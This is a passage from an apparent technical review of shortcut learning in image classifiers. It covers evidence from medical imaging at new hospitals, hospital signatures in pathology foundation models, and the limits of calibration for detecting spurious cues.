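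A region can also receive a high score when both models rank it lower than expected, so the model may not use every bright region. Achara and colleagues tested whether the regions mattered by changing them. Hiding the regions linked to the task greatly reduced accuracy. Weakening the model's response to shortcut regions while strengthening its response to task regions generally reduced performance differences between groups.

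One of the five datasets was Waterbirds, which has a planted cue. But training the comparison models requires a label for the suspected cue. The method can show where a known cue acts and which images it affects, though finding an unknown cue requires another method.

### Tracing a prediction to the training images

Bacha and George search the training data for the source of a shortcut. Their method measures how similarly a training image and a test image would change the network's weights, and calculates which pixels of the training image affect this similarity most. This produces a map of the training image specific to one test prediction. For example, when a training image contained both a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person for a test image of a person and the dog for a test image of a dog.

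This could help explain mistakes whose cause ordinary maps don't show. If a model wrongly labels a bird "waterbird", a map of the test picture may highlight the bird, while maps of the most influential training pictures may all highlight the lake. Bacha and George report that the method exposed shortcuts based on small patches, which conventional maps missed. They also hid the highlighted regions in training images and retrained the network to test whether those regions had influenced what it learned.

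## Field evidence: models tested at new hospitals and sites

Testing a model at a hospital or site that supplied none of its training images can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. If the model does much worse there, its accuracy may have depended on something specific to the source of its training images. Researchers have found many such drops in accuracy, mostly in medicine, but a drop alone doesn't show which cue the model used.

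### What a new site can and cannot show

A new hospital may have a different scanner, older patients, milder cases, or doctors who apply the diagnosis more strictly. Accuracy can therefore fall even for a model that uses only the core cue, for example if the disease is harder to see in the new patients. Steady accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the core cue either, because a spurious cue may predict the label at both hospitals.

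Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network to name the animals in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. It misclassified about 19% of new pictures from the same cameras and about 41% of pictures from other cameras. The network may have learned the backgrounds, since a fixed camera always shows the same scene. Other local conditions, such as the light or the camera's angle, probably contributed, because cropping the pictures to the animal removed most of the background but still left error rates of about 8% for the same cameras and about 20% for the others.

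### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet, using images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives AUC.

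| Training images | New images from the training source | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The joint model outperformed the single-hospital models only when the test mixed images from the two hospitals, where it scored 0.931. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as the single-hospital models, so the additional training data does not seem to explain the gain.

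Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image for likelihood of pneumonia. It scored an AUC of 0.861 because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. AUC is calculated from pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without. Based on the group sizes, the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH in about 73% of pairs, which the rule ranks correctly. The hospitals are reversed in about 2%, which it ranks incorrectly. Both images come from the same hospital in the remaining 25%, and the rule gets half of those right by chance, for an expected AUC of about 0.86.

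The joint model still had the highest score in Indiana, so pooling the data may have helped somewhat. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the three models' confidence intervals overlap.

A further experiment changed only the link between hospital and disease. The researchers drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the models did about as well in Indiana as on internal test images. When one hospital had a rate of 9% and the other 1%, scores on internal test images rose, but scores in Indiana did not. This is good evidence that the models used the difference in rates.

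It is unclear how the models recognised the hospital. A separate network trained to do so identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. Heat maps suggested that this network relied partly on the markers that show the left or right side of the body. Zech and colleagues say they could not fully assess what else contributed.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Early COVID-19 classifiers had a more extreme version of this problem. Developers often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly, so a model could get a perfect score on held-out images from the same sources without using any signs of disease in the lungs.

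DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive images from a public GitHub collection and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The PubMedCLIP classifier that relied on written annotations used the same two sources. DeGrave et al.'s networks lost half their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on internal test images and poorly on the GitHub and NIH images, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from one region.

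The researchers then checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, including a logistic regression on features from a frozen ImageNet backbone. The gap also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes differences in labelling a less likely cause.

Attribution maps highlighted side markers, arrows and image edges. To test the markers directly, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. This shifted the predicted odds of COVID-19 towards the class the new marker came from, and did so more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, so the model probably used the patient's position. These edits gave evidence about particular cues, which the test in Spain could not do.

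DeGrave and colleagues also warn that shortcuts may still account for part of a model's accuracy at a new hospital. For example, if more men than women test positive at both hospitals, a model can gain accuracy at both by recognising a patient's sex. They found that networks could recognise sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either source, and that differences in patient position also carried over between sources. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

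One can also search the data for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one named cue. If such a network can separate a collection's positive images from its negative ones, a diagnostic model could use the same cue. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain other shortcuts that the networks were not designed to detect.

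### Chest drains and skin markings

Some shortcuts still work at a new hospital because doctors everywhere follow similar practices, such as placing chest drains in patients with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a classifier trained on the NIH images. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

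Doctors most need the model to find the patients without a drain, because nobody has treated them yet. The model would also score well overall at a hospital that uses drains in the same way, so the problem appears only when someone scores patients with and without drains separately. The gap between the two scores doesn't measure exactly how much the model relies on drains. Untreated lung collapses may be smaller and harder to see, which would lower the score even for a model that ignored drains.

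Winkler and colleagues (2019) came closer to measuring reliance. They tested a melanoma classifier on pictures of 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without surgical ink on the skin. Without ink, it classified 90 of the benign moles correctly. With ink, it classified only 49 correctly and labeled the rest melanoma. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the marked pictures, it classified 104 correctly. The moles were the same each time, so the ink must account for most of the difference.

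*Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a classifier for lesions that all needed removal. The researchers kept images with surgical markings in the data. They argue that the markings were probably less of a problem because the data contained no benign lesions, but acknowledge that doctors might have outlined thicker melanomas more often.

### Race and other patient attributes

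Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99, including at hospitals that had supplied no training images. Body mass index and the distribution of diseases predicted race with AUCs of only 0.55 and 0.61, so they do not explain the result. The networks still succeeded after the researchers filtered out either coarse or fine detail. The researchers did not identify what signal the networks used.

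The researchers trained these networks to predict race, so the study doesn't show that diagnostic models rely on it.

Yuzhe Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested diagnostic models for X-ray, skin and eye images in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They measured fairness gaps, which are differences in error rates between groups such as patients of different races. Models that encoded attributes such as race more strongly tended to have larger gaps. Methods designed to stop models from using these attributes as shortcuts reduced the gaps on new images from the training source, often with little loss of accuracy. The models that were fairest on the original data were often not the fairest at new hospitals.

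A likely reason is that such methods correct for the correlation between an attribute and a disease at the training hospital, which can differ at other hospitals. Choosing the model whose features encoded the attributes least gave fairer results at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap at the training hospital. Developers can do this without data from the new hospital, but this rule of thumb comes from a limited set of tasks.

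### Hospital signatures in pathology backbones

The most detailed current evidence comes from pathology, where doctors diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue. Laboratories cut, stain and scan the tissue in slightly different ways, so each laboratory's images have recognisable features. Developers now usually start from a pathology foundation model, a backbone pretrained on millions of small tissue images called patches, mostly without labels.

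de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these backbones on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and asked what those neighbours had in common with it. Their Robustness Index is

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same hospital),

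with both counts added up over all patches. A value above 1 means that cancer type affects similarity more than the hospital does.

Suppose a breast cancer patch from hospital A has ten nearest neighbours:

| | From hospital A | From another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3 | 2 |
| Another cancer | 4 | 1 |

Five neighbours share its cancer type and seven share its hospital, so this patch alone would give an index of 5/7, or 0.71.

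Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. The table shows four of the other models, with the accuracy of linear probes trained to predict the cancer type and the hospital.

| Backbone | Robustness Index | Cancer type | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 83.0% | 99.3% |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 82.9% | 98.7% |
| UNI | 0.88 | 71.3% | 95.6% |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 75.4% | 96.0% |

Of these four backbones, the two that predicted cancer type best had the lowest indexes. The test patches came from the same five hospitals as the training patches, so de Jong and colleagues question whether the higher accuracy would hold at a new hospital.

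A high index alone is not enough to recommend a backbone. In this dataset, two random patches have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a hospital, so a backbone that returned random numbers would score about 1, higher than nine of the ten backbones.

### How far errors trace to look-alikes from the same hospital

To connect the index with mistakes, de Jong and colleagues examined the training patches that voted for the wrong label when a nearest-neighbour classifier made an error. They limited this to breast and colon cancer, for which they had patches from all five hospitals. If the hospital made no difference, one in five of the wrong votes would come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch.

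All ten backbones had a higher share than that. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong votes came from the same hospital. For example, a colon cancer patch could receive the label "breast cancer" because it resembled breast cancer patches that the same laboratory had stained and scanned.

Removing the hospital signature would not necessarily eliminate 95% of the errors. When a backbone groups patches by hospital, the neighbours that vote correctly also come mostly from the same hospital as the patch being classified. Some misclassified patches may contain too little information to identify the cancer, and would be hard to classify even if every laboratory used the same stain.

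### Deficits in twenty backbones

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended this work in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. Their benchmark, PathoROB, contains about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the study with the company Aignostics, reports that all 20 backbones tested had robustness deficits. Their features could be used to identify the hospital a patch came from with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital it had associated with healthy tissue.

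PathoROB uses a different version of the Robustness Index. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give the formula:

RI = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours with the same tissue label from another hospital, and OS counts neighbours with another tissue label from the same hospital. In the example above, SO is 2 and OS is 4, so the newer index is 0.33. The three neighbours that share both properties drop out because they could be similar for either reason. The index runs from 0 to 1, and for the same set of neighbours it exceeds 0.5 exactly when the older one exceeds 1.

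The two headline results are therefore on different scales. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) cite scores from 0.463 to 0.877 from the PathoROB preprint. No backbone reached 1, but the features of the best ones encoded tissue type clearly more strongly than the hospital. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) summarises this research as showing that features encode the hospital and scanner more prominently than biology. That summary describes nine of the first ten backbones well but is too broad for the strongest current ones.

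The preprint also found that backbones trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. According to BIFOLD, those that combined images with text reports were among the best. But Ramos and colleagues found that for ordinary photographs, caption-trained backbones were the most sensitive to camera and compression traces. Pretraining that makes a model robust to one kind of technical trace may therefore not make it robust to another.

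### Margins for individual patches

An average index can hide a group of patches for which the hospital still dominates, and it can leave many patches out. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node images from breast cancer patients, Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of patches contributed to the newer index, depending on the backbone. The other patches had no SO or OS patches among their 11 nearest neighbours, so the index compares backbones on different patches.

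Their alternative gives every patch its own margin:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO),

where d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest SO patches and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest OS patches. If these distances are 0.30 and 0.20, the margin is −0.10/0.50 = −0.2. The negative sign means that patches from the same hospital with the wrong tissue label are closer than patches from elsewhere with the right one.

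The table shows results on Camelyon for seven of the 20 backbones tested. The accuracy figures come from nearest-neighbour classifiers that predict whether a patch contains tumour and which hospital it came from.

| Backbone | Tumour | Hospital | Median margin | Patches with margin of 0 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
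| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | −0.44 | 99.3% |

CONCH and Hibou-L detect tumours equally well, but in Hibou-L's features the hospital outweighs the tissue type for almost every patch.

Grisi and colleagues also tested whether the margins, which describe what the features encode, predict how much a classifier relies on hospital differences. They trained linear probes on sets of patches in which the correlation between hospital and label increased from zero. Backbones with higher median margins lost less accuracy as the correlation grew. On three datasets, the rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy was 0.88 to 0.93 when the test patches came from hospitals in the training set. It was 0.64 to 0.85 at other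 hospitals, probably because moving to a new hospital also causes other problems.

The margin is little better than the simpler index for choosing a backbone, since the index predicted these losses about as well. The margin is more useful for finding the patches at risk, which all 20 backbones had, including those with good medians. Both measures need hospital labels, and neither can detect a cue that nobody has recorded.

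### Accuracy on new slides and at new hospitals

A strong hospital signature does not always cause a large loss of accuracy at a new hospital. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* reports tests of ten backbones on two tasks. Accuracy stayed high across hospitals and scanners when the task was to detect whether a whole slide contained a tumour, but it clearly fell when the task was to classify patches into several tissue types. This drop had not shown up in a test that mixed patches from all sources. Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 lost the most accuracy and Virchow2 and UNI2-h the least, which broadly agrees with their margins on Camelyon.

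Results for sarcomas, a rare group of tumours, are also fairly encouraging. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* changed the staining and scanning under controlled conditions. Several backbones still performed well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pathology backbones with ordinary ResNets on altered images and on test sets chosen to differ from the training data. The pathology backbones consistently did better, but medium-sized ones matched or beat larger ones, so a larger backbone is not necessarily more robust.

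Images from a single hospital can have signatures too. Ebbert and Della Corte used nine prostate biopsies from nine patients at one Dutch centre. They classified patches by Gleason pattern, which describes how abnormal the glands look, and compared accuracy between training on patches from the same slide as the test patches and training on patches from the other eight slides.

| Backbone | Same slide | Other slides | Accuracy in identifying the slide |
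|---|---|---|---|
| HistoEncoder | 79.6% | 59.7% | 90.3% |
| UNI | 76.7% | 51.9% | 84.6% |
| Phikon | 74.6% | 47.7% | 84.6% |
| Virchow2 | 71.8% | 47.2% | 81.0% |

All seven backbones in the study lost about 20 to 27 points on other slides. Part of this loss must come from real differences between patients' tumours. Nine slides are too few to rank the backbones firmly, but HistoEncoder, which was pretrained only on prostate tissue, encoded slide identity most clearly and was also the most accurate on other slides.

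### How far remedies go

Some remedies don't require retraining the backbone. Stain normalisation recolours every image to match a reference, and batch correction adjusts the features to remove differences between hospitals. According to BIFOLD, methods of this kind can substantially reduce the errors these differences cause but can't yet eliminate them. Ebbert and Della Corte note that even combining stain normalisation with batch correction did not remove the drop in performance across centres.

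Batch correction can fail when hospitals have different rates of disease. Suppose a feature is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and 90% of patches from hospital A show tumour, compared with 10% from hospital B. The simplest correction subtracts each hospital's average, which is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. A tumour patch from A becomes 0.1, and a normal patch from B becomes −0.1. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.2 because the correction removed a difference that came from disease rates, not staining.

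Other researchers change the backbone's features through further training. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained a small adapter on strongly altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the resulting features. They say only that these features may be more robust across sources.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. After fine-tuning, the average PathoROB index of ten backbones rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The table shows some of the results.

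| Backbone | Average index before | Average index after | Camelyon before | Camelyon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.478 | 0.907 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.011 | 0.244 |

The five Camelyon hospitals supplied no images for this fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to new sources. General performance also improved, as the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6 and nine of the ten backbones became better at predicting gene activity from tissue images.

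Much of the hospital signature in Phikon-v2 may come from the scanner, although other laboratory differences could also contribute. Filiot and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, the backbone grouped patches from three of the Camelyon hospitals into one cluster and put patches from each of the other two in a separate cluster. The first three hospitals used the same model of scanner, and the other two each used a different one. After fine-tuning, the patches clustered by tumour status instead of by hospital.

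The remedy has limits, since Phikon's index remained well below 0.5 on Camelyon and no backbone reached 1. The researchers work at Waiv, the company that released two of the fine-tuned backbones, so an independent test would be useful. A higher index also doesn't show how many fewer diagnostic errors a model would make at a new hospital.

### Products in clinical use

Few public reports, including those from 2025 and 2026, describe an approved imaging product that failed in routine care because of an identified spurious cue. The skin-marking study is the closest of the cases above because Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial classifier, but they tested it in an experiment, not in routine care. The pneumonia and COVID-19 networks were research models, and the pathology studies tested backbones with simple classifiers.

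The lack of reports is weak evidence that such failures are rare. To document one, a hospital would first have to learn the correct diagnosis in enough cases to notice a pattern of errors. Someone would then have to test the product on images that differed only in the suspected cue. Without that test, a collapsed lung missed because the patient had no chest drain would look like any other missed diagnosis.

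## Calibration studies: whether confidence reveals a wrong cue

A diagnostic classifier gives a confidence with each label, even if nobody ever checks the diagnosis. If confidence fell whenever a spurious cue misled the model, a doctor could review the uncertain cases and catch many of the mistakes. But calibration studies only measure whether confidence matches accuracy, so a model that relies only on a shortcut can have a calibration error of zero.

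### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence equals its chance of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true label and P̂ the confidence. Of 100 predictions with 80% confidence, for example, about 80 should be correct.

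A reliability diagram groups test predictions into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|,

where n is the number of predictions, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. The table works through an example with 100 predictions in three bins.

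| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of predictions × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90–100% | 50 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.07, so confidence differs from accuracy by 7 percentage points on average.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the result depends partly on how researchers choose the bins and is unreliable for small test sets. They also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, which needs no bins.

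Another weakness of ECE matters more for spurious cues. It compares averages within each bin, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a bin contains 50 birds on their usual background and 50 on a misleading one, all classified with 80% confidence. If the model is right about every bird on the usual background and 60% of those on the misleading one, accuracy in the bin is 80% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero.

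### Temperature scaling

The usual way to correct confidence after training is temperature scaling. A network computes a score zₖ for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. For example, if the scores for two classes differ by 4, the model's confidence is 98% with T = 1 and 88% with T = 2. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on held-out images.

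Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same positive number. This doesn't change which score is highest, so the predicted labels and accuracy stay the same. For the same reason, scaling can't remove a shortcut. If replacing a lake with a forest changed the model's answer before scaling, it still does afterwards.

### From overconfident to underconfident networks

Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their time were usually overconfident. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned to recognise 200 bird species had an ECE of 9.19%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.85%. For a 110-layer ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, the same method cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

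Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further by becoming more confident. Larger networks can do this more easily. In one run on CIFAR-100, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse, raising the test loss.

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues reported that newer networks, including vision transformers, were better calibrated than older ones and that their calibration degraded less under distribution shift. For a few years, it seemed that improving accuracy might also solve the calibration problem.

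*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested that idea on six ImageNet models. The three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were more accurate than the three older ones but less well calibrated. They were underconfident on ordinary test images, where the older models were overconfident. The table compares one model from each generation.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
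|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (older) | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| ConvNeXt (newer) | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

Temperature scaling made ConvNeXt the better calibrated of the two. Hekler and colleagues did not determine why the newer models were underconfident. The cause could be their design, their larger pretraining sets or training methods that discourage high confidence.

The ranking changed on medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. On all four, the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were better calibrated than the transformers (the vision transformer and BEiT). Temperature scaling helped less on three of the four datasets than it had on ImageNet. A backbone chosen for its calibration on ImageNet may therefore not be the best calibrated one on medical images.

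### Confidence under distribution shift

Distribution shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy. This worsens calibration in an overconfident model but can improve it in an underconfident one. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set, Hekler and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

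This improvement comes from two errors cancelling, so recalibration can undo it. Suppose a model is right 88% of the time with an average confidence of 80%, and temperature scaling raises its confidence to 88%. On blurred images, accuracy falls to 70%, while average confidence falls to 72% without scaling and 80% with it, leaving gaps of 2 and 10 points. Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA, where temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of image corruption.

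*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also notes that a temperature tuned on labelled source images often fails under shift. It proposes choosing the temperature from unlabelled images at the new site, by matching a foundation model's probabilities to those of a model trained for the task. This requires no new labels, but the foundation model's confidence then depends on a second model that may have its own shortcuts.

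Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new scanners, different tissue stains and other countries. On average, models fine-tuned from backbones such as DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both ordinary and shifted test images. A separate comparison indicated that the benefit came from pretraining, not from the backbones' larger size.

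They also found that an easy way to improve single models' calibration under shift was to add unrelated photographs of textures to the images used to choose the temperature. About one texture photograph for every ten ordinary images worked well. But calibration on ordinary test images often got worse, probably because the extra photographs lower the model's confidence on everything.

Pretrained backbones can still become badly overconfident under a severe shift. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 frozen feature extractors on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy*. Some were pretrained on such images and others, including a version of DINOv3, on ordinary photographs. One baseline used random filters with no pretraining. The researchers trained a linear probe on each extractor, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. The table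 gives averages over four classification datasets, with cloud at the third of five levels.

| Features | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | ECE, cloud | ECE, cloud, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on satellite or aerial images | 84.7% | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Pretrained on ordinary photographs | 83.9% | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |
| Random filters | 73.9% | 0.039 | – | – |

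On clean images, the random filters were about as well calibrated as the pretrained backbones, though about ten points less accurate. Low ECE is therefore weak evidence of good features.

Cloud made almost every model strongly overconfident. Under the heaviest cloud, the random filters had the highest ECE of all 16 models. Temperature scaling did not help because the researchers had chosen the temperature on clean images, as a developer normally would. Replacing the linear probe with a Gaussian process, a classifier with a built-in estimate of uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but raised it from 0.036 to 0.108 on clean images.

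Calibration on clean images also did not predict which backbone would be best calibrated under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues compared the clean and cloudy rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The value was 0.07 for calibration and 0.39 for accuracy.

The corruptions are synthetic, and the two groups of backbones differ in design and size as well as in pretraining images. Heavy cloud also hides everything in the image, including the core cue. Like the other studies of shift, this one shows that confidence can become unreliable when conditions change, but it doesn't identify a spurious cue. Identifying one requires knowing how the cue and the label are related.

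### A perfectly calibrated shortcut

A model can be well calibrated without learning much. If half of all patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. Lehmann and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. A model that relies on a shortcut can be more accurate than this one and just as well calibrated.

Suppose 1,000 chest X-rays show 500 patients with a collapsed lung and 500 without. A chest drain is visible in 75% of the first group and 25% of the second. A model detects the drain perfectly and ignores the lungs.

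| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 375 | 125 |
| No collapsed lung | 125 | 375 |
| Model's probability of a collapsed lung | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A collapsed lung is present in 375 of the 500 patients with a drain and 125 of the 500 without one, so the model's predicted probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 match the true rates exactly. Its predicted label is correct for 75% of patients and its confidence is always 75%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet it misclassifies all 250 conflict images, in which the patient has a drain or a collapsed lung but not both.

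Scoring patients with and without drains separately wouldn't reveal the problem if the test images came from the same source, because the model is calibrated in each group. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, cite earlier work showing that ordinary training tends to calibrate models within each group. When the disease is more common in one group, a model calibrated in each has to treat the groups differently.

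The problem shows up on a balanced test set, where half the patients in each group have a collapsed lung. The model's probability is 0.25 too high for patients with a drain and 0.25 too low for those without one. Its ECE rises to 0.25 because its confidence is still 75% but its accuracy is only 50%. The average probability over all patients still matches the disease rate of 0.5, so a developer who compared only those two numbers would miss the error.

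On Waterbirds, a calibrated model that used only the background would be most confident about the worst group, waterbirds on land. Of the training images with land backgrounds, 3,498 show landbirds and 56 show waterbirds, so the model would label every one "landbird" with 98% confidence and be wrong about all 56 waterbirds.

Poor calibration at a new hospital can therefore be a warning sign of a wrong cue, but good calibration there is only weak evidence that the cues are right. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove when calibration carries over, assuming that the mix of images changes but each image keeps the same chance of each label. It carries over if and only if, among images with the same predicted probabilities, the average true chance of each label is the same in both places.

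The drain model therefore stays calibrated at any hospital where 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one have a collapsed lung. But in an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet, the model would give every patient a probability of 0.25, which would be far too low if half of them had a collapsed lung.

*The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) found that better calibration can accompany more shortcut use in language models. The study compared five models on eight text classification tasks. It counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the words that contributed most to it were among those most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. BERT and RoBERTa made more such predictions than DeBERTa and BART but tended to have lower calibration error.

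This evidence does not cover vision models, and the pattern has exceptions. When sorting questions by type, BERT made the most shortcut-based predictions and had by far the highest expected calibration error (ECE). The definition of a shortcut is also broad enough to include the word "awesome" as a cue for a positive review.

### Whether low confidence flags conflict images

Confidence can give some warning if a model uses both the core cue and the spurious one. In the earlier example of a duck on a lake, the bird added 4 to the score and the lake added 1, giving a confidence of 99%. If the background is instead a forest that contributes −5, the model predicts "landbird" with only 73% confidence. Someone who reviewed all predictions below 80% confidence would catch this mistake.

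Low confidence becomes a less useful warning as the model relies more on the background. If the bird added only 1 to the score, the total in front of the forest would be −4, and the model would give the wrong answer with 98% confidence.

Lehmann and colleagues tested a similar review under their simulated shifts by setting aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence and measuring accuracy on the rest. This raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to nothing as the corruption got worse. On average, about 10% of the test predictions were wrong, had confidence above 90%, and came from images whose features the corruption had changed more than usual. The share was 14% for backbones pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Image corruption caused these mistakes rather than a planted cue, but a doctor who relied on low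 confidence to find errors would miss confident mistakes from either source.

### Correcting the probability for each cue group

If a developer knows the cue, its effect on the model's probabilities can be partly removed. Kina and Petersen treat a shortcut as a calibration problem in which the model has learned a different disease rate for each group. They want every group to be calibrated to the same rate. For a patient in group g with predicted probability r, the corrected probability is

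f(r) = (π\*/π_g)·r / [(π\*/π_g)·r + ((1 − π\*)/(1 − π_g))·(1 − r)],

where π_g is the disease rate in that group in the training data and π\* is the common rate.

In the drain example, π_g is 0.75 for patients with a drain, and π\* can be 0.5. A probability of 0.75 then becomes

(0.667 × 0.75) / (0.667 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

This is the right answer for a model that used only the drain, since the drain no longer counts as evidence. A probability of 0.9 becomes 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. In that case the model also used other evidence in the image, which the correction keeps.

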